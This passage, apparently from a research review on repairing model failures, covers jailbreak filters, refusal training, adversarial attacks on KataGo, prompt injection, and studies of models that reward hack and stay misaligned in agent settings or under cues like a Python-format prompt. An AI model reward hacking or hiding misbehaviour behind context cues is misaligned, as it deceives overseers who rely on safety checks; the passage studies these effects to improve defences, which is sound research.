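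The most effective defence was a filter, a separate language model that checks each request before the chatbot receives it. Fine-tuning the filter on the variants cut the success rate of new attacks of the same types more than 240-fold. The success rate fell more than 15-fold for modified versions of the six strategies that were not in the training data, such as versions with a different text encoding. The filter rejected only slightly more harmless requests after fine-tuning.

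The unseen attacks were all variants of an attack the filter had trained on, so the experiment doesn't measure protection against a new strategy. A simpler defence, which blocked requests that matched automatically written text patterns, did well on attacks of the same types but lost much more of its effect on the modified versions than the filter did. That would be expected if the patterns captured the surface form of the examples.

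Peng and colleagues also compared variety with repetition. When they used fewer variants, they repeated examples to keep the training set the same size. Across both test sets, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average when only the original examples were repeated, and about 1.3% of the time with the full number of variants. Since the amount of training data was the same, the difference came from the variety of the examples.

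The filter didn't change the chatbots, so the original attacks would work as well as before if someone removed it. The result is therefore not evidence that a model can learn the intended rule from a few expanded examples. The procedure for generating variants could still supply data for a patch, but developers would have to check that the variants differ in more than topic. Variants that imitate one example's style may leave most of the factor table empty.

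### How refusals fade with distance

In a factor table, two inputs count as related if they share values. Another approach is to measure the distance from a new input to the nearest training example. Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) did this for refusal training in *The Evaluation Game*. They fine-tuned three models to refuse 47 jailbreak prompts, then tested them on 2,999 others. For each test prompt, they measured the distance between the model's internal representation of it and that of the closest training prompt.

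The table shows how often each model refused. The last two columns are estimates from a fitted curve, using the distance measure that showed the strongest effect.

| Model | Before training, all prompts | After training, all prompts | After training, near the examples | After training, far from the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.9% | 80.8% | 100% | 22% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.1% | 85.6% | 96% | 57% |
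| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.5% | 73.6% | 87% | 26% |

The training hardly affected general knowledge, and the models refused at most one of 30 harmless requests. An overall check would therefore have made the patch look successful. But on distant prompts, Llama refused less often than it had on average before the training. Those prompts may have been harder for it from the start, so distance may not explain the whole difference.

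The size of the drop also depends on how the researchers measured distance. When they used the average state of the last layer, Llama's refusal rate fell from 93% to 52%. Refusals declined with distance in all three models under each of the three measures reported for this training set-up.

The training was narrow in other ways too. The models saw each of the 47 prompts about 34 times, and the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters. More varied prompts might have made the models refuse more widely, but the researchers didn't test this. The results show that a patch can work almost perfectly on prompts similar to its examples and still miss much of the failure region.

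The overall refusal rates overstate the reach of the repair because Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues selected about 87% of the test prompts for being close to training examples or in the lower part of the distance range, and only 384 at random. This suited their purpose of tracing the curve. Developers who test on paraphrases of their own training data get a similar imbalance by accident. They can detect it by measuring each prompt's distance from the training examples before they trust the average. If few prompts are distant, they need to add more, and a single prompt per combination is far too few to measure a failure rate.

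## Repeated rounds of attack and repair

After patching a model, developers can have a fresh adversary (a human or trained attacker) search for failures the patch missed. If it finds any, the developers can train on those too and let it try again. The best-documented example is KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Since 2022, KataGo's creator and outside researchers have repeatedly patched one weakness, but newly trained attackers have kept exploiting it.

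### How KataGo misjudges a ring

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Many fights are races between two groups that surround each other, so a strong player has to count liberties correctly.

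KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks ahead from the promising moves. Search effort is measured in visits, the number of search steps per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at about 64 visits.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use that copy's network to predict replies. It won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 72% when KataGo used 10 million. But it plays so badly against other opponents that amateurs can beat it.

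The attacking program wins with a single trick. It lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then surrounds the resulting ring of KataGo's stones from outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first. Amateurs see this easily, but KataGo's network badly overestimates how safe the ring is. One of the researchers learned the trick and beat several top programs with it by hand.

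KataGo's creator, David Wu, offered an explanation in a comment on *Go has been un-solved*. KataGo's network was convolutional, which means each layer passes information only between nearby points on the board. An easy way for such a network to count liberties is to pass a running total along the group, with each stone adding its liberties. That works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the total can travel all the way round, and the network can then count the same liberties again.

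On this account, the proxy rule is "add up the neighbours' counts" and the intended rule is "count each liberty once". Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so self-play provided little training signal for anything more complicated.

Wu also compared matched pairs of positions. When he broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement disappeared. This shows that the ring matters, but not that double counting is the reason. Wu was only a little over 70% confident in the general explanation. Three other Go programs misjudged rings in the same way when he tried them.

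### The first patch

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from hand-written ring positions. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found more kinds of ring. KataGo played these games out against itself as usual and learned from the results, so the patch supplied only the rare starting positions. After two months, the network's predictions had changed dramatically in many ring positions, although some kinds seemed harder to learn than others.

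*Early adversarial training* reports that the patched May 2023 version of KataGo, playing without search, won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the attacker that had prompted the patch. After further training against the patched version, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. It still built a ring, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of in the corner.

Tseng and colleagues repeated the exercise with two later versions. The table shows the results before and after the patch. The last column gives the attacker's total training compute as a share of KataGo's.

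| KataGo version | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, unpatched | Original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Same attacker | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attacker | 512 | 91% | 6% |
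| May 2024 | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Same attacker | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

With equal search, the May version of KataGo lost more often than the December version. Tseng and colleagues highlight win rates of 65% against the December version and 56% against the May version, which look like slow progress, but KataGo had 16 times as much search in the second case. Five more months of patching therefore brought no visible protection against a new attacker. KataGo hadn't necessarily become worse at handling rings, because each version faced a different attacker.

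During those five months, Wu made a second targeted repair, adding positions in February 2024 from the two attackers that had beaten the December version. By May, the ring attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's from 91% to zero in 200 games. A new attacker then beat the May version by building a larger, more oblong ring. That attacker also beat the December version at 65,536 visits in 35% of games, more often than the attacker trained against that version did. KataGo was therefore already weak against these larger rings in December, but the earlier attacker had not found that weakness.

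The gift attacker exploits a different mistake. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back. The superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, blocks that capture, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives.

Wu examined these positions in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. When he changed the superko rule, the network's predictions stayed the same, so KataGo had apparently learned to ignore the rule. Superko almost never affects the best move, and similar shapes occur in normal games where the gift does no harm. Training on rings wouldn't be expected to correct this separate misgeneralization. Older versions misjudged these positions too, so the ring patch probably didn't cause the problem. Extra search fixes it more easily than it fixes the ring problem, because the harm appears within two or three moves.

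### Nine rounds of training

KataGo's official training used few ring positions and depended on people to find new ones. Tseng and colleagues tested a more intensive procedure, starting from the unpatched 2022 network and the original attacker. Each round had two steps:

1. They trained the defender until its results stopped improving, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself.
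2. They trained the attacker against the new defender until it won most games at a chosen level of search or used up its compute budget.

The defender learned from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the attacker, so the 18% of games played against the attacker supplied about 10% of its training data. Tseng and colleagues chose this share after a preliminary experiment. With 20% or more attack data, the program often became much weaker at ordinary Go, and with 5% or less it was slower to learn to beat the attacker. Even the chosen share seems to have weakened the program, since the unpatched 2022 network won 66% of games against the final defender with equal search.

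Each defender soon won more than 95% of games against the latest attacker at 256 visits, though few reached 100%. The defenders also continued to beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, although a commenter on *Go has been un-solved* had predicted that a network would learn to avoid rings in one corner, forget this while learning about the next corner, and keep repeating the cycle. The defenders probably retained what they had learned because the games from every earlier round were still in the training data. Tseng and colleagues hadn't planned this, but other developers who patch in rounds could keep earlier games deliberately.

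A final attacker, trained after the ninth round of defence, won 59% of games against the defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had never trained against more than 512 visits. Its total training compute was 26% of the defender's, which includes KataGo's original training and all the earlier rounds.

All nine attackers built rings, but they varied the details, especially the group inside. One used a very large inner group, several used small ones, and the last attacker usually made a compact diamond. People who know how to beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat them all, but each new variation could defeat a defending program that had just learned to handle the previous ones.

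The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did badly once the defender searched with even 16 visits. If Tseng and colleagues had stopped after round eight, their defender would have looked fairly secure. But the ninth attacker beat that defender and all the earlier ones, even when the defenders searched extensively. Tseng and colleagues think the three weak attackers got stuck during training. An attack may therefore fail because the attacker was poorly trained, even if the patch is weak.

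All nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), or 1.3% of the compute used to train the original network. Finding the attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as much. At the same average per attack, finding 100 attacks would take about 57,000 GPU-days, more than two and a half times the compute used for the original training. Because learning to beat a known attack takes little compute, Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for less compute-intensive ways to generate many different attacks.

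The share of attack games in the nine-round procedure was dozens of times that in KataGo's official training, and a new attacker still won, so the share of targeted data does not seem to have been the main limit. But each round added little variety, because its games were against only one attacker. Once that attacker had found a kind of ring that worked, its training gave it little incentive to explore others.

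### Attackers without the history

The ninth attacker had learned from every earlier round, an advantage an outsider would not have. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more attackers against the final defender, without access to the intermediate versions. One began from an early stage of the original attacker's training, before it had learned to build rings. It still discovered a ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the defender's compute. The other began from the finished original attacker and won 91%.

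Both won far less often when the defender searched more. At 4,096 visits, they won only 4% and 5% of games, whereas the original attacker had quickly learned to beat the unpatched KataGo at that level. The nine rounds had therefore made the program harder to beat for an attacker that had not been through them.

It is difficult to say how much harder. The two attackers had stopped improving when their training ended, but the original attacker had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked. The ninth attacker's results show that winning strategies still existed at high levels of search. A failed attack is more reassuring when developers have fixed the attacker's budget in advance, which they need to do before signing off a patch.

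### Whether the network's design was to blame

If KataGo misjudges rings because its convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring points, a different design might avoid the problem. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program built on a vision transformer, in which any point on the board can exchange information directly with any other. They estimate that it matched top human players at 32,768 visits. It also won two of three games against professionals.

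They then trained the original attacker further against it. The attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again by building a ring. Even without this extra training, it won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, although it was a very weak player.

The failure therefore doesn't require a convolutional design. The likelier cause is self-play, in which both sides have the same blind spot and large rings rarely arise. This fits the scarce-data part of Wu's explanation better than the part about convolution. The test covers only one moderately sized transformer, and Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper one would do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network combining convolution with a transformer defended better against the ring attacker than a purely convolutional one, so the design may still affect how often the program fails.

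According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, training to fix particular blind spots continued through 2025. KataGo has since released its own transformer networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, describes them in *Transformers are here* as significantly stronger, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but gives no results against ring attackers. Given Tseng and colleagues' experiment, the change of design alone is not a good reason to assume that the weakness is gone.

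### The same cycle in other models

*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a small experiment on a neural network that works out which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. A trained attacker could fool the network 91.2% of the time. After the network was trained on attacks for ten epochs, the same attacker succeeded 16.2% of the time, and the network's accuracy on ordinary data fell from about 96% to 94.5%. Successful attacks on the network's weakest point dropped by 96%, but a retrained attacker found a new weak point.

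With language models, the attackers have often been people. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a classifier to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt. Contractors then searched for injuries that the classifier missed, sometimes with a tool that suggested changes to the text, and the researchers retrained the classifier on what the contractors found. Afterwards, contractors took 26 minutes to find a failure with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. The classifier did as well as before on ordinary text.

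Doubling the attacker's effort is an improvement, but a person who can find one failure in 44 minutes can still find about ten in a working day. Redwood had hoped for a classifier in which it could find no failures. It later acknowledged that it had fallen well short of this and that serious failures remained.

More rounds can also make the data more useful for other cases. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds in which people wrote natural language inference examples to fool the current model, which the researchers then retrained. Models trained on these adversarial examples made 26% fewer errors on a test set compiled by experts than models trained on examples people wrote without trying to fool a model. The adversarial examples also varied more in vocabulary and grammar, which may explain part of the gain. But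 all the examples were about a small set of passages, so it isn't clear how far the improvement extends.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues trained classifiers based on language models of many sizes to resist attacks. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples but more compute to reach a given level of robustness. Attackers with more compute succeeded more often, even against models trained to resist them. At the sizes tested, extra compute helped attackers more than defenders, although the trends suggest this could eventually reverse for larger models.

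*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, makes a more general argument against relying on repeated patches. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. Training a detector on the benchmark's attacks should help it recognise more varied forms, but the attacker always moves last and can search for whatever the new detector misses. The most robust defences in the benchmark restrict where the agent may get the information it passes to its tools, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. The agent's safety then depends less on the model having learned the right rule.

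### A higher cost or a rule never learned

KataGo's history is some evidence that repeated patching makes attacks harder. After nine rounds, attackers without access to the earlier versions could no longer win often against a defender that searched extensively. The attacker that beat the December 2023 version built nearly the same inner shape every time, which suggests that the official patch had left fewer weaknesses to exploit.

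But the compute needed for a successful attack did not rise steadily. The attacker that beat the May 2024 version needed 293 GPU-days of additional training, compared with 1,098 for the one that beat the December version, even though both started from the same earlier attacker. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the December attacker trained slowly because of its training schedule and because it had happened on a shape that was hard to improve. Either way, the compute used for one successful attack is a noisy measure of how well a patch worked.

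The variety of winning attacks is stronger evidence that KataGo had not learned a general rule for rings. Even after training had almost eliminated its losses to the previous attacker, KataGo repeatedly lost to new attacks that used a larger ring or a different shape inside it. A player who understood why the original attack works would not be fooled by these changes.

Wu gives a reason to be cautious about this conclusion. Ring fights can differ in an enormous number of ways, including the size of the ring, the state of the group inside and the number of liberties on each side. Ordinary races to capture are just as varied, and some remain difficult for professionals after a lifetime of study. KataGo became good at ordinary races through vast amounts of self-play. It may have learned a lot about rings and still have many gaps, and an attacker needs to find only one of them.

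The second repair partly fits this account. KataGo took several hundred million training steps to learn to beat the original attacker, and it learned to beat the December attacker much faster. It may have been building on what it had already learned about rings. But the December attacker's nearly fixed shape would also have been easy to learn as a special case.

The right reply to these attacks was simple, so the general difficulty of ring fights can't fully explain the losses. In the main ring attacks that Tseng and colleagues found, KataGo only had to capture the small group inside the ring before it lost the ring. Its training had included many games decided by that move, but it still missed the move when the shapes changed.

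## Telling a changed rule from a learned exception

KataGo learned to beat nearly every attack it trained on, but new attacks kept working. A patched model can fail like this for two reasons. It may have switched to the intended rule, or one close to it, and still make mistakes on hard cases. Or it may have kept the proxy rule and learned an exception for inputs that resemble the patch data.

The mouse whose patch consists of mazes with the cheese along the top wall may have learned either "go to the cheese" or "go to the corner, unless the cheese is along the top wall". Both rules earn full reward on the ordinary mazes and the patch mazes, so the training reward can't distinguish them. An exception's condition, such as "along the top wall", can be narrow or broad. If it covered the whole failure region, the mouse would behave exactly as if its rule had changed.

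The two explanations make different predictions, though mostly of degree.

| Where to look | If the rule changed | If the model learned an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen variant families | Failures become rarer there too | Failures stay near their old rate, except in families that resemble the patch data |
| Related tasks | Some improvement where the same rule applies | Little or no improvement |
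| Internal activity | The intended feature drives the output on all inputs | The proxy's mechanism still works, and something overrides it on patch-like inputs |
| Further training | The old behaviour returns slowly | The old behaviour returns quickly |

The predictions about internal activity and further training separate a changed rule from a learned exception less reliably than they seem to, because a model that has changed its rule can keep the old mechanism without using it. A model may also have neither learned the intended rule nor added an exception, but switched to a new proxy rule, as Jha and colleagues' networks did when given small amounts of targeted data.

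### A patch that helped beyond its own construction

In natural language inference, BERT tends to label one sentence as implying another whenever the second reuses the first one's words. For example, it labels "The lawyer saw the actor" as implying "The actor saw the lawyer". In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) asked whether BERT failed to represent sentence structure or represented it but failed to use it. If BERT only failed to use it, a few training examples of one construction should help with others; otherwise, BERT would need many examples of each construction.

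The researchers took sentences from BERT's usual training set and used a program to swap the subject and object. They paired each original with its swapped version, which they labelled as not implied by the original. Some of the new sentences were odd ("A lot of noise made the carriage") and some labels were wrong. They then fine-tuned BERT on about 297,000 ordinary sentence pairs plus 101, 405 or 1,215 of the new pairs.

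Accuracy rose from 28% to 46%, 71% and 73% respectively on test sentence pairs that share their words but in which the first doesn't imply the second. Accuracy on the ordinary test stayed at 84%. The table breaks the gain down by sentence construction.

| Construction | Sample pair (no implication) | No patch | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The senators mentioned the artist / The artist mentioned the senators | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
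| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors / The doctors saw the manager | 41% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw / The banker called the tourists | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists / The presidents saw the tourists | 45% | 59% | 69% | 81% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers / The senators helped the managers | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
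| Unbroken stretch of the first sentence | The managers near the scientist shouted / The scientist shouted | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% |
| Whole clause of the first sentence | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author / The athletes saw the author | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% |

The patch contained only swapped sentences, but 405 examples, equal to 0.14% of the ordinary training set, also greatly improved BERT's performance on three other constructions. A narrow exception for swapped sentences can't explain that improvement. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already represented much of the relevant structure and needed only a little targeted training to use it.

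The constructions that didn't improve complicate this. Passives stayed far below chance, and Min and colleagues think BERT's pretraining may have taught it too little about them. Most of the pairs in the last two rows also stayed far below chance, but two kinds came close to it with 1,215 examples. Pairs like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" followed by "The senators ran" went from 41% to 49%, and pairs like "The managers heard the secretary resigned" followed by "The managers heard the secretary" went from 2% to 50%.

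A cruder rule that accepts the second sentence only if it keeps the first one's words in order would also produce much of this pattern. The order changes in the sample pairs for the four constructions that improved, but not in those for the passives or the last two rows. The results on true passives also fit this rule. "The authors were supported by the tourists" does imply "The tourists supported the authors", but the order is reversed, and accuracy on such pairs fell from 100% to 67%. On true and false passives together, the patched model did worse than guessing. The word-order rule can't explain the gain from 2% to 50%, and Min and colleagues didn't test it. BERT may have moved partly towards the intended rule and partly towards a better proxy.

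The patch also made BERT more likely to reject an implication, whether or not it held. On pairs that share their words and where the implication holds, accuracy fell from 96% to 77%. This 19-point loss was smaller than the 45-point gain on the pairs where it does not hold, so BERT also became better at telling the two kinds of pair apart.

### Readers that learned where the trap was

A model trained on much more targeted data can learn something much narrower. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, introduced Adversarial SQuAD, the test with a misleading sentence at the end of each passage. To try to remove the weakness, they generated a misleading sentence for each training example and trained a reading model called BiDAF on these examples together with the originals, so about half of its data was targeted.

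After retraining, the model's F1 score, which measures how many words its answer shares with the correct one, rose from 34.8 to 70.4 on the misleading passages. It scored 75.1 on ordinary passages, so the repair looked nearly complete. Jia and Liang then moved the misleading sentence from the end of the passage to the start and used different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". The retrained model scored 39.2, hardly better than the 34.3 of a model without the extra training. They suggest that it had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the fake answers used in training.

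*Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (Wang and Bansal, 2018) repeated this with a stronger model and compared two kinds of targeted data, each making up 20% of the training set. One kind always had the misleading sentence at the end. The other put it in random places and drew fake answers from the whole training set. The table gives F1 scores.

| Training data | Ordinary passages | Sentence at the end | Sentence at the start | Sentence anywhere | At the start, new fake answers |
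|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| Plus sentences at the end | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| Plus varied sentences | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

The amount of targeted training data was the same in both cases, so the difference came from what the examples had in common. The position of the sentence mattered most. Models trained with it always at the start had the opposite weakness, scoring 79.8 when it was at the start and 60.2 when it was at the end. Models trained with a fixed set of fake answers lost less than four points when the set changed.

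The varied data removed two cues the model could use to recognise a trap, but the test sentences were all still generated in much the same way. A model that had learned to spot their style would score just as well as one that had learned to read more carefully.

### Repairs that depend on context

A language model can learn an exception that applies throughout a whole setting, such as chat. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that had learned to reward hack, which means exploiting flaws in how a task awards reward, and had become misaligned more generally. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety training on chat-like prompts reduced these models' misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of the misalignment remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

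Dubiński and colleagues studied how such conditions arise. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. They then asked it matched pairs of questions on other subjects. The model never gave a misaligned answer when the user was bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

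The effect was larger with insecure code. GPT-4o trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) included an instruction to format answers as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with just 20% insecure code.

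In their experiment closest to a patch, they trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. Misaligned answers to general questions almost disappeared. They were about ten times as common with the Python format, but still only 0.41%. The later training on good data therefore also removed most of the misaligned behaviour cued by the format, and what remained is much weaker evidence of a learned exception than the results from mixed data.

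The cues can be hard to guess. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer personal questions as Hitler would, always with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without that instruction, the models almost never gave Hitler as their name. Some did when the instruction was "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite but uses most of the same words.

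These conditions probably arise because the good examples never contain the features that distinguish the bad ones. Mai and Kaczér (2026) tested this in *ContextLift* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of bad security, legal or medical advice. Adding 1,080 general examples with good answers cut the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 34–38% to 2–6%. But adding one sentence before the question about the user's situation, set in the same field as the bad advice, brought many of the misaligned answers back.

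They then replaced half of the general examples with copies of the other half, adding a sentence describing a situation to each copy and keeping the good answers the same. The table shows how often the model gave misaligned answers when the test question came with a sentence from the field.

| Examples added to the bad advice | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
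| 1,080 general examples | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| 540 general examples, each used twice | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| 540, plus copies with an everyday situation | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| 540, plus copies with a situation from the bad-advice data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Repeating the examples unchanged had no effect. Adding everyday personal situations before the requests helped a great deal, so the model had partly tied its misbehaviour to the presence of any such situation. Using situations from the right field helped further. Copies with these situations added distinguish the rule "behave badly in this context" from the intended behaviour, and general safety data contain no such examples.

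Mai and Kaczér wanted to preserve the fine-tuned task, and the model still gave bad advice more than 90% of the time when users asked for advice in the field. They had therefore narrowed the condition under which the model gave bad advice without removing it. They used one fairly small model and one automated judge, but the gap between the last row and the general examples is large in all three fields.

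### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Researchers can also look inside a model for the old mechanism. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning often adds a "wrapper", a small transformation of something the model already computes. They pretrained a small transformer to count a given letter in a string, almost always *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some runs, every fine-tuning string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could keep counting *a* and add one.

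Several results suggest that the model still relied on counting *a*'s after Jain and colleagues trained it on a new task. It failed on strings where the number of *a*'s didn't have its usual relation to the correct answer. When the researchers removed between 5 and 15 neurons, selected to bring back the old ability, the model counted *a*'s well again and got worse at the new task. They could also still read the number of *a*'s from its internal states.

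Fine-tuning sometimes did more than add a wrapper. The model learned to count *b* properly if pretraining had included enough examples of counting *b* and the relation didn't hold in some of the fine-tuning strings. This matches Min and colleagues' results, where a little targeted data worked best on structure that BERT seemed to represent already.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined a repair in GPT-2 medium, an early language model. They first located units that push it towards insults and swear words. Each unit adds

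σ(*k* · *x*) *v*

to the model's internal state *x*. The vector *k* determines which states activate the unit, *v* is what the unit contributes, and σ is close to zero when *k* · *x* is negative. They then trained the model to prefer harmless continuations over toxic ones, using about 6,000 pairs. Its average toxicity score on provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

Many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted *x* so that it activated the toxic units less, while the units' own *k* and *v* had hardly changed. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the *k* of just seven units by ten, toxicity returned to 0.458, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as it had after the repair.

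Neither result shows whether a patch will work on new families. A shift in *x* could apply to every input, including unfamiliar ones, and the model would then behave as though its rule had changed. Some of the old mechanism may be useful, since a model has to represent insults to recognise them. An intact mechanism is better evidence that a repair is easy to undo than that it will fail on new families. In Guo and colleagues' models, for example, 100 harmless examples removed most refusals.

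### When a general rule costs less than exceptions

Research on grokking offers an account of when training replaces special cases with a general rule. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, then starts to get the new ones right after much more training. The usual task is modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by a fixed number such as 113.

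Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, describe a competition between a memorising solution and a general one inside the same network. Training minimises

classification loss + (α/2) · ‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the parameters and α sets how strongly training penalises it. This is L2 regularization again. Greater confidence takes larger parameters, so the penalty favours the solution that produces more confidence for a given parameter size.

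A general solution already handles new examples, so it doesn't need larger weights as the dataset grows. A memorising solution does, because it has to store almost every new example. Varma and colleagues call the number of examples at which both solutions need equally large weights the critical dataset size. Above that size, the network eventually settles on the general solution, even though it learns it more slowly.

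Experiments confirmed two predictions of the theory. A network that had already generalised went back to memorising when its training continued on far fewer examples than the critical size. Near the critical size, a network learned a mixture of the two solutions and reached only middling accuracy on new examples, 83% in one case.

For a patch, this suggests counting how many separate exceptions the data would require. A thousand passages with a misleading last sentence require only one, "ignore the last sentence", which takes little capacity to store. If the misleading sentence's position varies across passages, the model needs a different solution. The reversal also suggests that a repaired rule could decay if later training contains too few of the cases that made exceptions take up a lot of capacity. Both points go beyond the experiments by Varma and colleagues, who didn't start from a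 model with an established proxy rule. Such a model may need only a small addition to that rule to cover the patch data. But a pretrained model may already have most of what the intended rule needs, which would reduce the extra capacity that rule takes up.

The evidence outside arithmetic is thin. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, looked for a critical data size in IMDB film reviews and Yelp business reviews. They had to induce grokking by initializing a one-layer transformer with parameters ten times their normal size. On IMDB, the model's accuracy on new reviews stayed around 50% for about 350,000 steps before jumping to 87%.

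Accuracy depended less sharply on the amount of data than in arithmetic. With more IMDB reviews, final accuracy rose gradually from about 67% to about 80%. On Yelp, discarding 90% of the data lowered accuracy by only about 5%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that language is too complex for an abrupt switch. They also report that a case study on instruction tuning fits their account.

Even within arithmetic, the critical size depends on the set-up. Zhu and colleagues saw grokking with 2,000 of the 12,769 possible sums, or 16%, whereas *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports none with 25% or less. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) reports that larger models needed more data on IMDB but less on modular addition. Researchers still rely heavily on these small tasks, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) also uses modular arithmetic. The idea of a critical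 size helps explain why variety matters, but developers can't yet use it to work out how many examples a patch needs.

### What each check can show

Matched pairs are the easiest check because they need no access to the model's internals. Developers compare prompts that make the same request but differ in a feature that marks the patch data or the original failure, such as the position of a misleading sentence or the presence of code. They also need a control, such as an everyday sentence, because any added sentence can change the answer. In Mai and Kaczér's models trained with general safety data, adding an everyday sentence led to misaligned answers only 1.1% of the time in the security model and 1.7% in the legal model, but 11.7% in the medical model. The added sentence can also change what the user seems to be asking. After Mai and Kaczér's repair, the remaining failures were mostly on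 prompts where the added sentence implied a request for advice in the model's field. Matched pairs can also miss exceptions tied to cues that nobody tested.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a feature from a model's internal states. It can show that the model contains the information, but not that the model uses it. Kirichenko and colleagues' network could recognise birds even though the background determined its answers. Jain and colleagues had a related problem when they fine-tuned story-writing models to stop producing plot twists. Probes could still detect twists in the models' internal states, but this could be because a model has to detect twists to avoid them. For comparison, they used one model pretrained on stories with twists and another pretrained on stories without them, which at least shows what high and low probe scores look like.

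Researchers can go further by intervening on the model's internal activity or parameters and observing what it then does. Lee and colleagues' seven units could clearly restore toxic text, but multiplying a vector by ten may put the model into a state that no real prompt would produce, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary users can bring the behaviour back. Removing neurons has a different weakness: if researchers search for the neurons whose removal best restores an old ability, the search itself may produce some of that ability. Running the same search on a model that never had the ability would show how much the search contributes.

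Relearning speed needs a similar control. In Jain and colleagues' story experiment, the most effective fine-tuning method reduced the share of stories with twists to 12%, the same as in a model pretrained on stories without twists. The researchers then trained both models to write twists, which revealed a difference that the equal starting shares had hidden. At the larger learning rate, the model that had once written twists reached 56% after 30 steps and 69% after 300, compared with 31% and 44% for the other model.

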